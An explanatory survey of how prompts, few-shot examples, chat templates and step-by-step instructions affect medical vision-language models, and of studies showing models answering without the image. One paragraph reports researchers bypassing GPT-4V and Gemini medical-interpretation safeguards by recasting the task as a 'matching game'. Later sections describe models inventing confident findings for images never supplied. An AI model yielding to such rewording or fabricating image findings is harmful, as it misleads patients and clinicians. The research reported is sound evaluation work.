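Random training questions may be poor demonstrations of a task. For *SMMILE*, Rabow, Kim and colleagues (2025) had nine doctors and two medical students design examples to demonstrate tasks. Each of the benchmark's 111 problems has a new image and question, along with at least two solved examples (3.65 on average). The researchers tested 15 models with and without the examples. A text-only language model, Llama 3.3, judged whether each open answer was correct, and clinicians then rated the answers independently. The table shows the percentage of answers judged correct for five of the models.

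| Model | AI judge, no examples | AI judge, examples | Clinicians, no examples | Clinicians, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6 | 49.9 | 33.3 | 43.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2 | 36.2 | 39.2 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 25.3 | 41.8 | 21.6 | 32.4 |
| MedGemma 4B | 27.7 | 36.9 | 27.0 | 32.4 |
| LLaVA-Med v1.5 | 21.7 | 10.2 | 22.5 | 10.8 |

Rabow and colleagues report that the examples raised scores by an average of 8 points, but the AI judge's scores they list for the 15 models give an average gain of 6.7, and the clinicians' ratings give only 4.2. The researchers think the AI judge may have accepted answers that copied the form of the examples but were medically inadequate. With so few problems, each of the judge's scores has a margin of error of about four points, so many of the smaller differences between models could easily be due to chance.

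Seven of the 15 models also scored lower with the AI judge than a baseline that picked one of the examples' answers at random and was right 27.9% of the time. LLaVA-Med's accuracy fell by more than half, which might be expected because it had trained on conversations about single images.

In the multiple-choice version of the benchmark, the answer options come from the examples, so a model sees the possible answers even without the examples themselves. Adding the examples in this version lowered the accuracy of 11 models and raised that of only three. The examples may therefore have helped some models on open questions mainly by showing which answers were possible, and less by showing how each one looks in an image.

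Studies from 2026 also found that the effect varies by model and task. In *NeuroVLM-Bench*, Trojachanec Dineva, Andonov and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify brain scans as tumour, stroke, multiple sclerosis, other abnormalities or normal. Their few-shot prompts contained four examples of each class. They averaged the F1 scores of the five classes, which range from 0 to 1, so that rare diagnoses counted as much as common ones.

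MedGemma 1.5 improved most, from 0.419 to 0.557, close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's score without examples (0.564). With examples, Gemini rose to 0.612. GPT-5 Chat went from 0.561 to 0.580, a change within the margin of error. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which had gained more than 16 points on the AI judge's scores in SMMILE, fell from 0.358 to 0.205.

The examples helped much less with naming the exact type of disease, such as the kind of tumour. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at this, improved only from 0.323 to 0.330, and GPT-4o got worse. Examples also lengthen every request, and with GPT-4o the average cost per scan rose from about half a cent to three cents.

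*MedGPT-oss* (2026) reports that including a single example in the prompt raised the score of its medical vision-language model on the Patient-trial task from 48.8% to 55.6%. The same change lowered the score of another medical model, Hulu-Med, from 51.0% to 47.0%. On a second task, Impression, the example made almost no difference to MedGPT-oss and lowered the score of a third model, Lingshu.

### Choosing and ordering the examples

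Rabow and colleagues also added one unsuitable example to each SMMILE problem and retested nine models. Average accuracy fell from 24.9% to 22.7% when they chose the extra example at random, and to 22.6% when it came from the same medical specialty. An example from the same specialty is therefore no safer than a random one if it demonstrates a different task. The effect varied widely between models, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved.

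More examples don't necessarily improve accuracy. Rabow and colleagues looked closely at five models, all of which did much better on problems with two examples than they did without any. On problems with more examples, the results varied, and accuracy often fell below the zero-shot level. This comparison can't show whether the extra examples caused the decline, because the problems also differed.

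Better selection of examples might avoid some of these problems. In *MedICL*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested ways of choosing examples for LLaVA-Med and measured how much of the reference answer appeared in its replies to open VQA-RAD questions. The model scored 29.7 without examples, 31.2 with random examples and 33.8 with the most similar ones. When 10% of the answers in the collection of examples were wrong, the score with similar examples fell to 28.1, lower than with no examples.

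Their full method scored 43.6. It picks examples with the same type of scan and a matching or neighbouring body part, then checks whether LLaVA-Med can reproduce each example's answer from the others. It puts the most similar example last and combines the answers from three prompts.

There are reasons to treat this result with caution. The finding that LLaVA-Med benefits from examples conflicts with SMMILE, though SMMILE used a later version of the model and scored answers differently. Oddly, the method scored lower without its ordering step (37.1) than without the whole selection stage, which includes ordering (39.8). And if Park and colleagues used the official VQA-RAD split, which Moor and colleagues found to leak, a "similar" example could have contained the same X-ray as the question.

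Rabow and colleagues found a much larger effect of order, which they call recency bias. They took 69 problems in which at least one example had the same answer as the new question, and varied that example's position. All nine models they tested did better when it came last, by up to 71 percentage points. When it came first, accuracy fell by up to 47 points.

A model that repeated the last answer in its prompt would show the same pattern, because it would be right whenever the matching example came last, even without using the new image. A doctor who doesn't yet know whether the X-ray shows fluid can't tell which example to put last. If the answer in the last example is "yes", recency bias makes a false "yes" more likely.

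Showing examples with different answers makes copying less useful. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) studied images of unusual anatomy, which models tend to describe as normal. For 170 questions, it gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick one typical and one atypical example in random order, each with its correct answer. The models still did worse on atypical images than on typical ones.

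## System prompts, chat templates and requests to reason

Most people who ask a medical assistant about an X-ray attach the image and type a question, without adding solved examples. Software builds the rest of the prompt.

Suppose a hospital runs the first version of MedGemma. The sample code in Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* sends the system prompt "You are an expert radiologist." along with the user's text and a chest X-ray. If the user types the question about fluid, the chat template combines everything into one input:

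| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Start of the text | A marker |
| Start of the user's turn | A marker that opens a turn, then the word "user" |
| System prompt | You are an expert radiologist. |
| Question | Is there fluid around the lungs? |
| Image | The X-ray's 256 vectors, with a marker on each side |
| End of the user's turn | A marker that closes a turn |
| Start of the answer | A marker that opens a turn, then the word "model" |

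The input ends just after the model's turn begins, so the most probable continuation is an answer. The word "Answer:" at the end of a Med-Flamingo prompt has the same function.

According to Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions*, Gemma's chat models have only two roles, user and model, so developers have to put system instructions in the first user turn. This applies to models up to Gemma 3, the basis of MedGemma 1 and 1.5. When a hospital deploys one of these models, only a blank line separates its instructions from the user's question, and the format does not give the hospital's instructions more authority. A model can also treat text inside an image as an instruction.

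### The recommended prompts

LLaVA-Med v1.5 probably has no standard system prompt. Li and colleagues test it with the "mistral_instruct" template, and Microsoft links the model to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 through its licence. According to PyTorch, a software library for training and running models, its template for that version of Mistral does not support system prompts. If LLaVA-Med v1.5 follows the same format, its medical manner comes from training and what the user types.

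Google's sample code for MedGemma has changed between versions. The code for MedGemma 1 includes the radiologist line, puts the text before the image and limits the answer to 200 tokens. The code for MedGemma 1.5, as shown in Hugging Face user zero0303's reproduction of Google's model card, *medgemma-1.5-4b-it*, has no system prompt, puts the image first and allows 2,000 tokens. A hospital that upgrades by copying the new code therefore changes the model, the system prompt, the input order and the token limit at once. If the answers improve, it can't tell which change was responsible.

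Sample code can differ even on a single web page. On the *medgemma-27b-it* page at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Google's code includes the radiologist line. The site's ready-made code omits it and limits the answer to 40 tokens, which is too short for most X-ray reports.

MedGemma 4B also comes in a version without instruction tuning, which needs no turns or roles. Google prompts it with an X-ray followed by the word "findings:", and the model continues the text as if completing a report.

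### What goes wrong when the template changes

During instruction tuning, the markers surround every question and answer, and the model learns to begin an answer after one marker and stop after another. If the software uses different markers, the input no longer matches the training examples. The model may then continue the user's question, or finish its answer and then write the user's next message.

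The choice of markers is arbitrary. Google tells developers who fine-tune a pretrained Gemma model that they can use any markers, as long as they use the same ones in training and when running the model.

Small differences in a template can still matter. Mistral AI's *Demystifying Mistral's Instruct Tokenization & Chat Templates* reports that users of the company's early models noticed inconsistencies in the templates and got better results by adjusting the spaces around the markers. This anecdote is about language models in general and doesn't indicate how much a stray space would affect an answer about an X-ray.

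A user may also receive the wrong template without knowing it. In the forum post *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a user reported that an online registry was supplying a template for a compressed Gemma 4 model that differed from the one in the model's own file. The supplied template ended right after opening the model's turn, without the empty reasoning section that Google now adds there for Gemma 4 models of this size when reasoning is off. Without that section, stray reasoning may appear in the output.

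Some templates also move all the images in a message ahead of its text. This is harmless with one X-ray and one question, but putting several solved examples in a single message would cause the same confusion as in MedVINT.

### How a system prompt can disappear

Programs differ in how they handle a system prompt sent to a model that has no system role. PyTorch's Mistral template stops with an error, which alerts the developer. In llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, the code change *Add `mistral-v1`, `mistral-v3`, `mistral-v3-tekken` and `mistral-v7` chat template types* silently puts the system text into the first user message without separate markers. The model then receives the instruction as if the user had typed it.

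Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* explains that Gemma 4 does have a system role. The marker that turns on reasoning also goes in the system turn, so a program that drops this turn would remove the hospital's instructions and turn off reasoning.

Evaluators sometimes give different system prompts to the models they compare. In the appendix to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, Google states that MedGemma has no system prompt, so only the general models received one. Their prompt described them as a radiology assistant for four benchmarks and as a medical assistant for the rest. The results tables list the scores side by side with no note of this difference.

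Google adjusted the prompts for MedGemma 1.5 by hand, using training and validation data to find ones that worked well, but it does not describe doing the same for competing models. Adjusting prompts this way is reasonable when preparing a model for use, but it makes small differences between models hard to interpret. Google warns that changing the prompt sometimes had a significant effect on scores.

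### What each instruction is for

The system prompt of a public demo called *MedGemma AI Assistant* combines most of the usual instructions:

| Purpose | Instruction in the demo |
|---|---|
| Role | The model is an expert medical AI assistant |
| Scope | It specialises in analysing medical images and writing radiology reports |
| Use of the image | It bases its analysis on visible evidence |
| Answer format | It writes a concise but comprehensive radiology report |
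| Caution | If asked about diagnoses, it emphasises that it can't replace professional advice |
| Permission to say the image is insufficient | None |

The demo provides no evidence that any of these instructions works. The instruction "always basing your analysis on visible evidence" adds no information about the X-ray, and the model may still rely on what the text makes likely rather than on the image.

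Google gave the general models a role when it compared them with MedGemma 1.5, but it published no scores without one, so the comparison doesn't show how much the role helped, if at all. In one test, a model given a role still scored poorly. For CT-RATE, a collection of chest CT scans, Google's question began "You are an expert radiologist for chest CT." Gemini 3 Flash received this along with its usual medical system prompt, and its F1 score, averaged over 18 conditions, was 8.5 out of 100, compared with 26.9 for MedGemma 1.5.

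Assigning the model a role in the prompt is more certain to affect the tone. The words "expert radiologist" make the language of radiology reports more probable, so a patient may get "no pleural effusion" instead of "no fluid around the lungs". Both mean the same thing, but the first sounds more authoritative.

Instructions about scope tell an assistant what it may discuss. A hospital might tell it to answer questions about chest X-rays and decline questions about skin. A 2024 study of GPT-4 with Vision and Gemini Pro Vision found that whether a model follows such instructions depends partly on how the user describes the task.

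Cautionary instructions mainly change the text around a diagnosis. GPT-4 had such instructions when it wrote LLaVA-Med's training conversations, but it still suggested a diagnosis for a lung lesion. A disclaimer may make a patient more likely to see a doctor, but it doesn't make the answer more accurate. Chatbots now include disclaimers less often than they used to.

### When a different format looks like a different ability

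Evaluators need answers that a program can read. For yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, Google told MedGemma 1.5 to end its response with "Final Answer: yes" or "Final Answer: no". A hospital that fills in a database automatically would need something similar. But such an instruction doesn't guarantee the format. In the ClinFusion tests, most of MedGemma 1.5's responses didn't use the prescribed format.

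Some measures of accuracy also give correct answers lower scores because of their style. On RadGraph F1, which compares the findings in generated and real X-ray reports, MedGemma 4B scored 29.5 without instruction tuning and 21.9 with it. Google attributes the lower score to differences in reporting style, and fine-tuning on reports from the same collection raised the score to 30.3. Fine-tuning may also have taught the model something about X-rays, so style probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

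On VQA-RAD, Google scored all the answers by their word overlap with the reference answers, and also scored the closed questions for accuracy. Between MedGemma 1 and MedGemma 1.5, the overlap score fell from 49.9 to 48.1, while accuracy on the closed questions rose from 69.1% to 70.2%. Someone who saw only the overlap score would conclude that MedGemma 1.5 was slightly worse.

On SLAKE, another set of radiology questions, the overlap score fell from 72.3 to 59.7 and accuracy on closed questions fell from 87.6% to 82.8%. According to the card that zero0303 reproduces, MedGemma 1.5 was less optimised for SLAKE's format. That may explain much of the fall in the overlap score, but the drop of almost five points on closed questions suggests that some answers also became less accurate. Google had also updated the prompt, which now allowed the model to "write out your argument" before a very short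 final answer.

### Permission not to answer

A portable X-ray of a very sick patient can be too dark, rotated or cut off at the base of the lungs, where fluid collects. If the assistant is asked whether there is fluid, the best answer may then be that the image isn't clear or complete enough to tell. A system prompt could explicitly allow this answer.

Google's benchmark prompts require the model to give an answer. When Google tested MedGemma 1.5 on photographs of the retina, it asked for the most likely stage of diabetic eye disease "even if you are unsure" and told the model it must choose one of five stages. For skin conditions, the model had to choose the most likely diagnosis. Forced choices make sense in a benchmark because every image has a recorded answer and a refusal would be hard to score. But a clinic that copied these prompts would get a definite answer even when a photograph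 was unusable.

A model that is allowed to decline may also reject a usable X-ray as insufficient, especially if the system prompt emphasises caution. A fair test would count refusals on usable and unusable images separately. Google's scores for MedGemma come from tests that force it to choose an answer, so they don't show whether it can tell usable images from unusable ones.

### Moving errors from one group of patients to another

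A prompt can change how often a model says "yes" without making it better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. Sensitivity is the proportion of patients with a condition whom the model identifies correctly. Specificity is the proportion of patients without it whom the model correctly clears. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity}}{2}$$

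Suppose that with one prompt, a model detects fluid in 90% of patients who have it and correctly reports none in 60% of those who don't. A prompt that makes the model more cautious about reporting fluid reverses these figures, to 60% and 90%. Balanced accuracy is 0.75 with both prompts, but the first produces more false alarms and the second misses more patients with fluid. Which prompt is better depends on whether a doctor will check the positive results and how dangerous it would be to miss the fluid.

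*Directing Generalist Vision-Language Models to Interpret Medical Images Across Populations* (2024) tested GPT-4 with Vision and Gemini Pro Vision with different prompts on three tasks: detecting malignant skin lesions, finding abnormalities on chest X-rays, and telling tumour tissue from the supporting tissue around it in microscope images. The balance between sensitivity and specificity differed significantly with the prompting strategy, the type of image and the patients' demographics.

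Gemini performed better than GPT-4 throughout. Its highest balanced accuracy was 0.67 for skin lesions, 0.75 for chest X-rays and 0.81 for tissue, where random guessing would give 0.5. A user with an ordinary prompt would probably have got worse results. Better prompts improved accuracy, but the researchers still considered both models unreliable for medical image analysis. Both models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, though the trade-off applies to any model that answers yes or no.

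Both companies had built in safeguards to limit medical interpretation, but the researchers could easily bypass them by rewording the task, for instance as a "matching game". The interpretations the models then gave were not necessarily reliable.

Both models were also worse at finding abnormalities on darker skin, on older patients' X-rays and in very dark or very bright images. A hospital that chooses its prompt by testing it on young patients could therefore get a different balance of errors in older ones. Google tells developers that adapting MedGemma through its prompt requires as much validation as any other adaptation, which is easy to neglect because changing a prompt takes only a few seconds. Google also warns that MedGemma may be more sensitive to the exact prompt than Gemma 3. The company has not evaluated or optimised MedGemma for conversations with several turns, so a prompt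 that works for the first question may work less well for a follow-up.

### Asking for an answer step by step

Many users ask a chatbot to think step by step, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. It often helps with mathematics and science, and a doctor might like to see the reasoning behind a diagnosis. In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method also helps with medical images.

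They compared two instructions on seven models. One called for a single word or phrase, and the other for step-by-step reasoning with the final answer in a box. They used five benchmarks: VQA-RAD, SLAKE, PathVQA, PMC-VQA (questions about figures from research articles) and OmniMedVQA (a large collection covering many types of scan). They ran each test three times and averaged the results. The table shows each model's average accuracy over the five benchmarks, in per cent.

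| Model | Type | Direct answer | Step by step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General, open | 62.4 | 59.1 | −3.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | General, open | 63.2 | 58.2 | −5.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | Medical, open | 70.4 | 61.9 | −8.5 |
| Hulu-Med-7B | Medical, open | 76.4 | 62.1 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General, closed | 72.1 | 67.0 | −5.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | General, closed | 50.5 | 46.2 | −4.3 |
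| Grok 4 Fast | General, closed | 58.4 | 57.0 | −1.4 |

Direct answers were more accurate than step-by-step answers in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was InternVL3 on PathVQA, where step-by-step answers scored less than 0.1 points higher. Reasoning helped Qwen3-VL on five benchmarks of non-medical images, so the model isn't simply bad at reasoning in words.

Wu and colleagues think the trouble begins when the model describes the image. In simplified form, a step-by-step answer has the probability

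$$p(d, r, a \mid q, z) = p(d \mid q, z)\; p(r \mid q, z, d)\; p(a \mid q, z, d, r)$$

where *q* is the question, *z* the image vectors, *d* the model's description of the image, *r* its reasoning and *a* the answer. A direct answer depends only on *q* and *z*.

A chest X-ray may show very slight blunting of the corner of the left lung, a weak sign of pleural effusion. A model that answers directly can use this sign without putting it into words. A model that reasons step by step may first write "both corners are sharp". It can still draw on the image vectors afterwards, but everything it writes from then on also depends on that sentence. It may then conclude "there is no pleural effusion", which follows logically from the sentence but may be wrong. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that models pay less attention to the image and more to their own text as the reasoning gets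 longer.

To test this explanation, the researchers blurred the images in OmniMedVQA by increasing amounts and gave them to Qwen3-VL and InternVL3. Accuracy fell sharply when the models reasoned step by step and more slowly when they answered directly. Step-by-step answers also lost more accuracy than direct answers when the researchers removed the image or replaced it with a black one.

That does not necessarily make direct answers safer. A model that still answers many questions correctly without an image must be relying partly on the text, which Wu and colleagues call "pseudo-robustness". A model that writes out its reasoning might also detect that the image is black and decline to answer. This would lower its accuracy score but would be the right response in a hospital.

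The two instructions also specify different answer formats, which weakens the comparison. In the ClinFusion tests, the Lingshu models didn't always keep to a prescribed format, so some of their apparent loss of accuracy here could come from answers that the scoring program failed to read. Hulu-Med's 24-point loss on SLAKE may partly reflect training on short answers. Still, a format problem in the medical models wouldn't easily explain why all the general models lost accuracy too.

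### Helping the model see before it reasons

Wu and colleagues then tried two remedies that add information to the prompt and need no further training. The first adds the coordinates of a box around the relevant part of the image, and the second adds a description of the image from an expert-level model. They tested both on SLAKE, the only one of the five benchmarks that provides such boxes.

| Model | Direct, no help | Step by step, no help | Direct, both remedies | Step by step, both remedies |
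|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.91 | 66.16 | 84.35 | 84.45 |
| InternVL3-8B | 73.99 | 68.71 | 85.11 | 85.29 |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.00 | 75.77 | 85.57 | 85.77 |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.37 | 63.24 | 88.50 | 77.85 |

Accuracy rose more for step-by-step answers than for direct ones in all four models. The box alone raised InternVL3's step-by-step accuracy by 7.0 points and its direct accuracy by 4.3. This supports the idea that poor perception was limiting the reasoning.

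Wu and colleagues also report that, with both remedies applied, three models scored higher with reasoning than with direct answers. The leads are only 0.1 to 0.2 points, so it is more accurate to say that reasoning stopped lowering their scores. Hulu-Med still did much better with direct answers.

The descriptions also make the result harder to interpret. If a description mentions fluid around the left lung, the model can answer the question from that text and score higher without getting any more information from the image. The box is a cleaner test because it marks where to look without describing what is there, although its location can still hint at the answer.

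Someone has to supply this help, and it has to be correct. Wu and colleagues suggest drawing it from existing reports, radiologists' notes and the reason for the referral. When they deliberately gave the models wrong boxes and descriptions, step-by-step accuracy fell severely. A junior doctor who marks the wrong side of the chest could therefore get a worse answer than one who marks nothing.

### Models trained to reason

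Asking a model to reason differs from training it to reason. Many recent models are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and they may reason at length before answering. Such training might teach a model to check its first impression of an image, which a single sentence in the prompt can't do.

Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast can both reason before giving a visible answer, but Wu and colleagues don't report whether they turned this feature on. If they did, even the "direct" answers may have followed hidden reasoning, and the comparison would measure only the effect of asking for more reasoning.

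Google turned on MedGemma 1.5's reasoning mode for seven text benchmarks, by adding an instruction to "think silently if needed", and left it off for the image benchmarks. This fits the idea that reasoning helps more with text than with images, but Google published no image scores with the mode on, so its choice shows a preference without showing how large the difference was.

The best evidence for reasoning training is indirect. Google reports that accuracy rose from 18.8% for MedGemma 1 to 26.4% for MedGemma 1.5 on the version of MedXpertQA, a set of hard medical exam questions, that includes images. It credits better reinforcement learning and better distillation (training a model to imitate stronger ones). The questions often include long case histories, which give the model plenty of text to reason about. But Google also trained MedGemma 1.5 on hundreds of thousands of additional medical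 images, which could have contributed to the gain.

Even the size of the gain is unclear, because the model card gives MedGemma 1.5 a score of only 20.9% on the same benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult general text-only test, accuracy fell from 39.1% to 33.8%. Google thinks the intensive training on medical images may have made the small model worse at tasks outside medicine.

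## Whether the answer depends on the image

Researchers test whether an answer depends on an X-ray by changing the X-ray and asking the same question again. They do this in four main ways.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | How often the text alone is enough for a correct answer | Whether the model uses an image when it has one |
| Replace it with a blank | The same, and whether the model notices that there is nothing to see | Whether the model uses a real image |
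| Swap in another patient's image | Whether the answer follows the picture | Almost everything, if both images call for the same answer |
| Use an image that contradicts expectation | Whether the picture can outweigh what is usual | Whether the encoder missed the detail or the language model overrode it |

Text alone is enough to answer some questions. If a user mentions that a patient has heart failure and a dull sound at the base of the right lung, a doctor could say that fluid was likely without seeing the X-ray. It is reasonable for a model to give the same answer without the X-ray, unless its answer describes the fluid as visible in the image. Getting the same answer with and without the X-ray also doesn't prove that the model ignored the image when it was provided, because the image may have agreed with the history.

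Removing an image and blanking it can give quite different results, so a small loss of accuracy on one test doesn't predict a small loss on the other. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, by Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 400 questions from PathVQA, PMC-VQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD. The model answered 56.5% correctly with the real images, 43.5% with a plain grey image and 34.5% with no image. Many of these questions need only a yes or no, so the 34.5% score suggests that the model often gave no usable answer. A version trained further on medical image questions did better with no image (54.8%) than with the grey one (46.3%). *Seeing without Looking* (2026) found that models fell nearly to chance without an image, but that most stayed well above chance with a black or blurred one.

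### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) examines how models respond when the image is missing and the prompt doesn't mention its absence. It defines a mirage as a confident description of an image that the user never supplied. This differs from an ordinary hallucination, in which a model may add a false detail to its description of a real X-ray.

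The Phantom-0 test has 200 open questions in 20 categories, from medical scans to street scenes. One asks, "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The researchers sent the questions without images or a system prompt. GPT-5 then checked each answer for a mention of a missing image or a sign of uncertainty. Answers with neither counted as mirages. This rule is a little too broad, because a model's refusal to read medical images as a matter of policy could also have counted as a mirage.

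All the frontier models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. A lesson plan from the University of Virginia lists rates of 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1.

Asadi and colleagues then told the models to base their statements "on the visual evidence in the data". Evaluators often use instructions like this, and the system prompt of the MedGemma demo contains nearly the same one. Adding the instruction made mirages more frequent, and most models now produced them 90 to 100% of the time. An instruction to use the image implies that there is one, so a model is more likely to describe an image than to object that none was provided.

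Mirages were less common in the companies' own chat applications, which may have safeguards, than when the researchers used the models through programming interfaces. But adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message brought the rates back up. Medical software might well add such a line automatically, even when an upload has failed.

The researchers told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached when none was, and asked for a diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five image types: chest X-rays, brain MRI scans, electrocardiograms, pathology images and skin moles. The model named diseases more often than it answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, although those two were among the most common single answers. Heart attacks, melanomas and carcinomas came up often, so a failed upload could send a healthy patient to hospital. The researchers tested only one model this way, and asking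 for a "final diagnosis" may have made it more likely to name a disease.

Mirages can also be falsely reassuring. When GPT-5 was asked to interpret a chest X-ray that didn't exist, it wrote a structured report with clear lungs and "No pleural effusion". If an upload failed, a patient with fluid around the lungs could receive that report.

### How much accuracy survives without images

Asadi and colleagues also ran ordinary benchmarks with the images removed and the prompts unchanged. They define the mirage score as

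$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of the 1,042 questions (43.8%) in MicroVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about microscope images, without being given the images. With the images, its accuracy was 61.5%. Its mirage score, which is its accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them, was 43.8 / 61.5, or about 71%.

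Across six benchmarks, four frontier models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average when the images were removed. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical benchmarks near the top of that range. The researchers also report that, for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy gained by adding them.

These figures sound worse than they are, because the mirage score doesn't correct for lucky guesses. MicroVQA questions have five answer choices, so random guessing would get about 20% right and earn a mirage score of 33%. If we subtract 20 points from GPT-5.1's accuracies with and without images, its mirage score falls from 71% to 57%. VQA-RAD is a more extreme case because the version tested has only yes-or-no questions. Random guessing would get half of them right, so the images can add at most 50 points.

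The study also gives enough raw counts to calculate three models' scores on two medical benchmarks. MedXpertQA-MM is the version of MedXpertQA that includes images.

| Model | MicroVQA, no images | MicroVQA, images | Mirage score | MedXpertQA-MM, no images | MedXpertQA-MM, images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 71 | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75 |
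| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 47 | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 |

Gemini 3 Pro, the newer of the two Google models, scored more than twice as high with the images as without them on both benchmarks. This contradicts the claim about every combination. The counts come from a later part of the study and may reflect a separate run, but they suggest that the headline average doesn't describe every model well.

Researchers fine-tuned a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with three billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, without seeing the X-rays, it beat every frontier model and outperformed the average radiologist by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

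This result is strong evidence against the benchmark. The small model was trained on 100,000 examples of ReXVQA's questions and answer options, and learning how they are worded was apparently enough for it to pick the right option. The result is much weaker evidence about whether a frontier model given the X-ray uses it. The radiologists presumably answered from the X-rays and had no such practice with the wording.

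In a smaller study, *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) used 60 questions from an Italian state exam for doctors, hand-picked because they seemed to need an image. Each question has a case history, an image and five options. The researchers tested four models ten times, with the real images and with blank placeholders.

| Model | Real images | Blank images | Drop in points |
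|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% | 5.6 |

Three of the models scored higher with blank images than the average human candidate did on the 2024 exam (74.8%). With 60 questions, each accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 7 to 11 points, so the three smaller drops are hard to tell apart.

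Felizzi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o depended most on the images. They also note that its score fell largely because it refused to answer, which counted as an error. When a blank replaced an endoscopy picture, it replied that it couldn't deduce anything from the image. This shows that GPT-4o could detect a blank, but not that it read real images more carefully than the other models did.

Some of the correct answers given without images were reasonable inferences from the text. One history describes a brown, rough, well-defined growth on a 73-year-old man who has several similar ones, which is nearly enough to diagnose a harmless seborrhoeic keratosis. Other answers had no such basis. For example, GPT-5-mini identified ECG electrodes on a chest X-ray it didn't have, citing their regular spacing, in an answer that also contained the words "NO IMAGE!" The questions may also have been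 in the models' training data, a possibility Felizzi and colleagues didn't check.

### Why a model does worse when told to guess

Asadi and colleagues next added a sentence to GPT-5.1's system prompt saying that the image had been removed and asking for a best guess. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried: MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro (a general test of college subjects). On MMMU-Pro, it fell in 23 subjects and rose in five.

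Training may explain why models answer less accurately when they are told that the image is missing. In training, questions about images nearly always come with an image and a definite answer. A prompt that leaves out the image without saying so still resembles those examples, so the model can draw on what it has learned about such questions, including which findings question-writers like to ask about and how correct options tend to be worded. It then describes an image that would fit the answer.

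The sentence about the missing image changes the prompt so that the likely continuation is cautious reasoning from the facts in the question, which makes less use of patterns that are hard to put into words. Asadi and colleagues describe answering with and without that sentence as two operating regimes. In support, they found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, as one would expect if the model had learned the benchmark's patterns. But they didn't examine the models' internal workings, and they present the explanation as an inference. They also asked for a written reason in the guessing prompt, which could have affected the answers.

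People who build benchmarks often ask a model to guess without the images and discard the questions it gets right. This would miss questions that the model answers correctly without the image only when the prompt implies there is one.

### Signs inside the model

All these experiments infer what a model does with a real image from what it does without one. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of the same behaviour while the image was present. They recorded the internal activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to sort the answers into two groups. In one group, the model had given the same answer in similar words without the image. In the other, it had objected that the image was missing.

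An ordinary probe could succeed just by recognising the topic of the question. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o mini reword each question four times and looked for pairs in which one wording led to a mirage and the other didn't. A probe trained on these pairs classified VQA-RAD answers correctly 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, where chance is 50%. A classifier given only the words of the answers reached 62% and 59%. A probe that compared activations with and without the image reached 97% and 96%, but the researchers had defined the groups by comparing answers with and without the image, so these high scores are less surprising.

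Accuracy was generally lower on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA. Ben-Levi and colleagues think this is because mirages come in two kinds. With "textual biases", the model answers from the question and makes no use of visual information. With "spurious images", it builds a false visual representation internally and answers from that. To measure how far the text helps, they calculated

$$\text{PHI} = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\emptyset)$$

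where *a*\* is the correct answer, *Q* the question and *Q*<sub>∅</sub> an empty prompt such as "What is the answer?" A positive value means that the question's text makes the correct answer more probable. For Ovis the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. Text therefore can't easily explain the mirages on VQA-RAD, which would leave spurious images as the cause.

If this is right, rewriting benchmark questions to remove textual clues would fix only one of the two kinds. The researchers call it a hypothesis because they found correlations and didn't intervene in the models. Their labels are also uncertain, because a model might examine an X-ray properly and still reach the answer it would have given without one.

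### Another patient's image

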